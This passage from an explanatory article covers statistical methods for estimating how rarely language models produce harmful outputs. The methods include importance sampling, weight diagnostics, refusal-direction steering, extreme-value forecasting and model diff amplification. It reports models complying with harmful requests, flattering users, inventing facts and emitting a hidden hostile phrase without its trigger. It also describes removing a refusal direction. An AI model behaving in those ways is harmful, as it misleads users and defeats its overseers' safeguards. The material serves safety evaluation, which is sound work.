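| Proposal | Produces first kind | Produces second kind | Weight, first kind | Weight, second kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 20% | 30% | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
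| Lopsided | 50% | 0.001% | 0.000008 | 0.6 |

A thousand draws from the balanced proposal contain about 500 failures and give the rate with a standard error of about 3%. A thousand draws from the lopsided proposal miss the second kind of failure 99% of the time, and the estimate is then about 4 in a million, less than half the true rate. In most of the remaining cases, a single response with a weight of 0.6 raises the estimate to about 604 in a million, about 60 times the true rate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

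A base model from before safety tuning is an obvious choice of proposal distribution because it usually fails more often. It may work for failures that tuning has suppressed but not removed. If tuning introduced a new kind of failure, however, the base model is a poor proposal, because the new failure almost never appears in its samples and has a huge weight when it does.

Long responses make the estimate less precise even when no kind of failure is missing, because each response's weight is a product over its tokens. Suppose the log ratio at each of 500 tokens varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The log weight then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 nats, and a thousand weighted draws give only about as much precision as seven equally weighted ones.

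### Checking the weights

That last figure is an effective sample size, which researchers compute from the weights w of the failing draws as

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size equals the number of failures when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one of them dominates. With the lopsided proposal, samples that contain one failure of the second kind have an effective sample size of about 1, which is a clear warning. In the 99% of samples without one, it is about 500 because all the observed weights are the same. The estimate looks excellent in those samples, although it omits most of the failures.

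Another diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The larger its shape parameter k, the more slowly the tail falls off. For positive k, the chance of a weight above w falls roughly like w^(−1/k). At k = 0.25, weights ten times as large are 10,000 times as rare, so they add little to the average. At k = 1, they are only ten times as rare, and weights too rare to appear in the sample contribute as much as the sampled ones. The fitted distribution has infinite variance once k reaches 0.5, and statisticians commonly distrust estimates with k above about 0.7.

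The Pareto fit can indicate weights larger than any in the sample, but only if they continue the pattern of the observed ones. Like effective sample size, it would miss the second kind of failure in the lopsided example. Comparing results from several proposals can help catch such failures. Testing the method on events whose true probability is known is a stronger check.

### Tests of importance sampling on language models

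Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran such a test on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each model always output its most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input, a string of independently drawn tokens. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token. Wu and Hilton found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and kept tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

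Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raised the target's score. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could use combinations of tokens, and it did better on the larger models. Both beat two methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations or output scores without searching for an input that produced the target.

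Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods of the second type, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating that hash's probability is easy if we treat the output as random. Single tokens are also an unrealistic target, since a developer could block them.

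Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) introduced estimates for whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first sampled five safety-tuned models 10,000 times on each of 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick the models, and compared the results with always choosing the most likely token. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

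| Model | One response, likeliest tokens | 10,000 sampled responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some of these responses. If it flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of requests at least one "harmful" response. The results for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest a lower error rate, at least on their outputs, but judging errors matter more as the true rate of harmful responses falls.

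To estimate the rates with fewer draws, Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering, or altering a model's internal activations as it runs. They found a direction in those activations associated with refusing and partly removed it. Removing more of it makes harmful responses more common but also moves the proposal further from the tuned model, so the weights vary more. To limit this variation, the proposal could also blend its next-token probabilities with the tuned model's, or switch to the tuned model after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, each token has the same probability under the proposal as under the tuned model, so the weight stops changing. They chose the combination of settings by searching on a tenth of the requests.

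With 1,000 draws per request, importance sampling gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless questions. Importance sampling was never less accurate than ordinary sampling there, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

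This agreement is good evidence that the method works for rates that 10,000 draws can measure. But the comparison left out requests that produced no harmful response in those draws, and developers need the method most for those requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate of harmful responses was 5 in a trillion. The model may really be that safe on that request, or the proposal may have missed the model's usual way of failing. An ordinary rewording of the same request had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000.

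Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events and checked the estimates against independent reference values. They train a copy of the model until it produces the event often, and use that copy as the proposal distribution. The training needs only a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to producing the event, not examples of it. A penalty whose strength changes with the effective sample size keeps the copy close to the original. For events that depend on certain tokens appearing, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included.

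That is a far larger improvement than steering gave, but the events were also far rarer, and ordinary sampling gets worse in proportion to rarity. The estimates are still rough, though good enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. On GPT-2, with 128 draws per estimate and events rarer than one in 10 million, the error stayed within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) in 95% of runs for an average event. The tests used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters and events with verifiable probabilities, so performance on harmful behaviour in a large model remains uncertain.

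### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Importance sampling has to reweight every failing text correctly. In a 2026 forum post, Pernice and Aranguri avoid the weights by extrapolating from more common failures. They take Qwen 3 4B and a copy with its refusal direction removed, and blend the two models' scores for each next token using a setting α, which is 0 for the less safe copy and 1 for the original. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of this rate and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

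For example, if the blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.7 and 3% at α = 0.8, extending the line gives 0.3% at α = 0.9 and 0.03% for the original model. A hundred draws per setting may be enough to detect the first two rates, but detecting the last would take thousands.

The reported reduction of up to 30 times in the number of responses needed applies to sorting requests, not to estimating rates accurately. The test used requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row, and measured how well the estimates separated those it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would not. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group had a higher estimate than one from the second. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would not change this score, because it depends only on their order.

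The method beat importance sampling in this test, but importance sampling used the unmodified less safe copy as its proposal, without the blending, handover and search that Angell and colleagues used to control the weights. Importance sampling also converges to the right answer given enough draws, provided its proposal can produce every failure, whereas more draws can't correct a straight line if the true curve bends near α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

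### From a test set to deployment

All these estimates except Wu and Hilton's concern a fixed prompt, but the worst prompt in deployment may never have appeared in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how likely that prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability, p, for each test query, then use the ten highest values to fit a line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in large samples, predicts such a line for a wide class of distributions.

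Suppose the top query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast for the top query is therefore about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, in 10,000 queries and about 1.7% in 100,000. A developer might see no failures in a thousand test responses and still expect at least one of 100,000 deployment queries to fail more than once in a hundred attempts.

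The main experiments tested several Claude models on queries seeking dangerous technical information. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, including forecasts from as few as 100 queries, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted all the queries, not just those with the highest probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

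For most of these results, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass to compute. The model could give the same information in many other words, so the true failure rate may be much higher. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku using sampled responses, and the forecasts were still accurate. But they sampled at most 500 responses per query, so the test covered only fairly common failures. Angell and colleagues propose using their estimates instead of the fixed sentence's probability. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst rates among the rest, and the predictions were close.

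Both forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test set. This is a serious restriction, because ordinary rewordings changed the estimated failure rate by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies would violate the assumption deliberately.

Some developers can see only a model's text, not its probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case. It generates random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and varies them, repeating until it reaches the behaviour of interest. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final set shows the behaviour, its estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 2 in 10,000. The researchers tested the method on excessively long and repetitive responses, using as few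 as 200 evaluations. The estimate depends on how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against reading it as a rate in deployment.

### Exaggerating what tuning changed

The methods so far need a definition of the failure in advance. Someone worried about unknown side effects of tuning can instead exaggerate the difference between the tuned policy and its base and see what appears. This is the idea of Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published by the interpretability company in 2025. At each step, the method computes the scores of both models for every possible next token and samples from

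amplified score = tuned score + α × (tuned score − base score), with α above zero.

Amplification multiplies each token's tuned probability by its density ratio raised to the power α, then rescales the results. Suppose tuning raised a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%. With α = 1, amplification raises it to about 9%. Over many tokens, these increases can make a response common even if the tuned policy rarely produces it, provided that tuning made the response much more likely than before.

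| Case | Ordinary sampling of the tuned model | Amplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful replies after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through an RLVR run | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A hidden hostile phrase, without the trigger that should release it | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The second case is closest to a forecast. The model had also refused 50,000 times before the RLVR run, but by the end of the run it complied once in 100 attempts. Amplification therefore revealed a side effect of training long before ordinary sampling was likely to. The experiments used small models and a few selected prompts, so they show that the method can work but don't measure how often it would miss something.

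Amplified frequencies are much higher than the real ones and can't be used as estimates of them. In the three cases, amplification multiplied the frequency by about 300, at least several hundred, and 100. The factor depends on α, the prompt and the length of the response, so there is no standard correction. In the RLVR case, the amplified frequency of 1 in 25 was also four times the rate the fully trained model reached. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviours and warns that it overestimates how common they are.

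An amplified model could serve as a proposal for importance sampling, since both models' probabilities are available and the weights would correct the frequency. Those weights would have the same problems with length and under-coverage as any others. Amplification also doesn't help with a failure that is equally rare before and after tuning, because the failure's density ratio is about 1.
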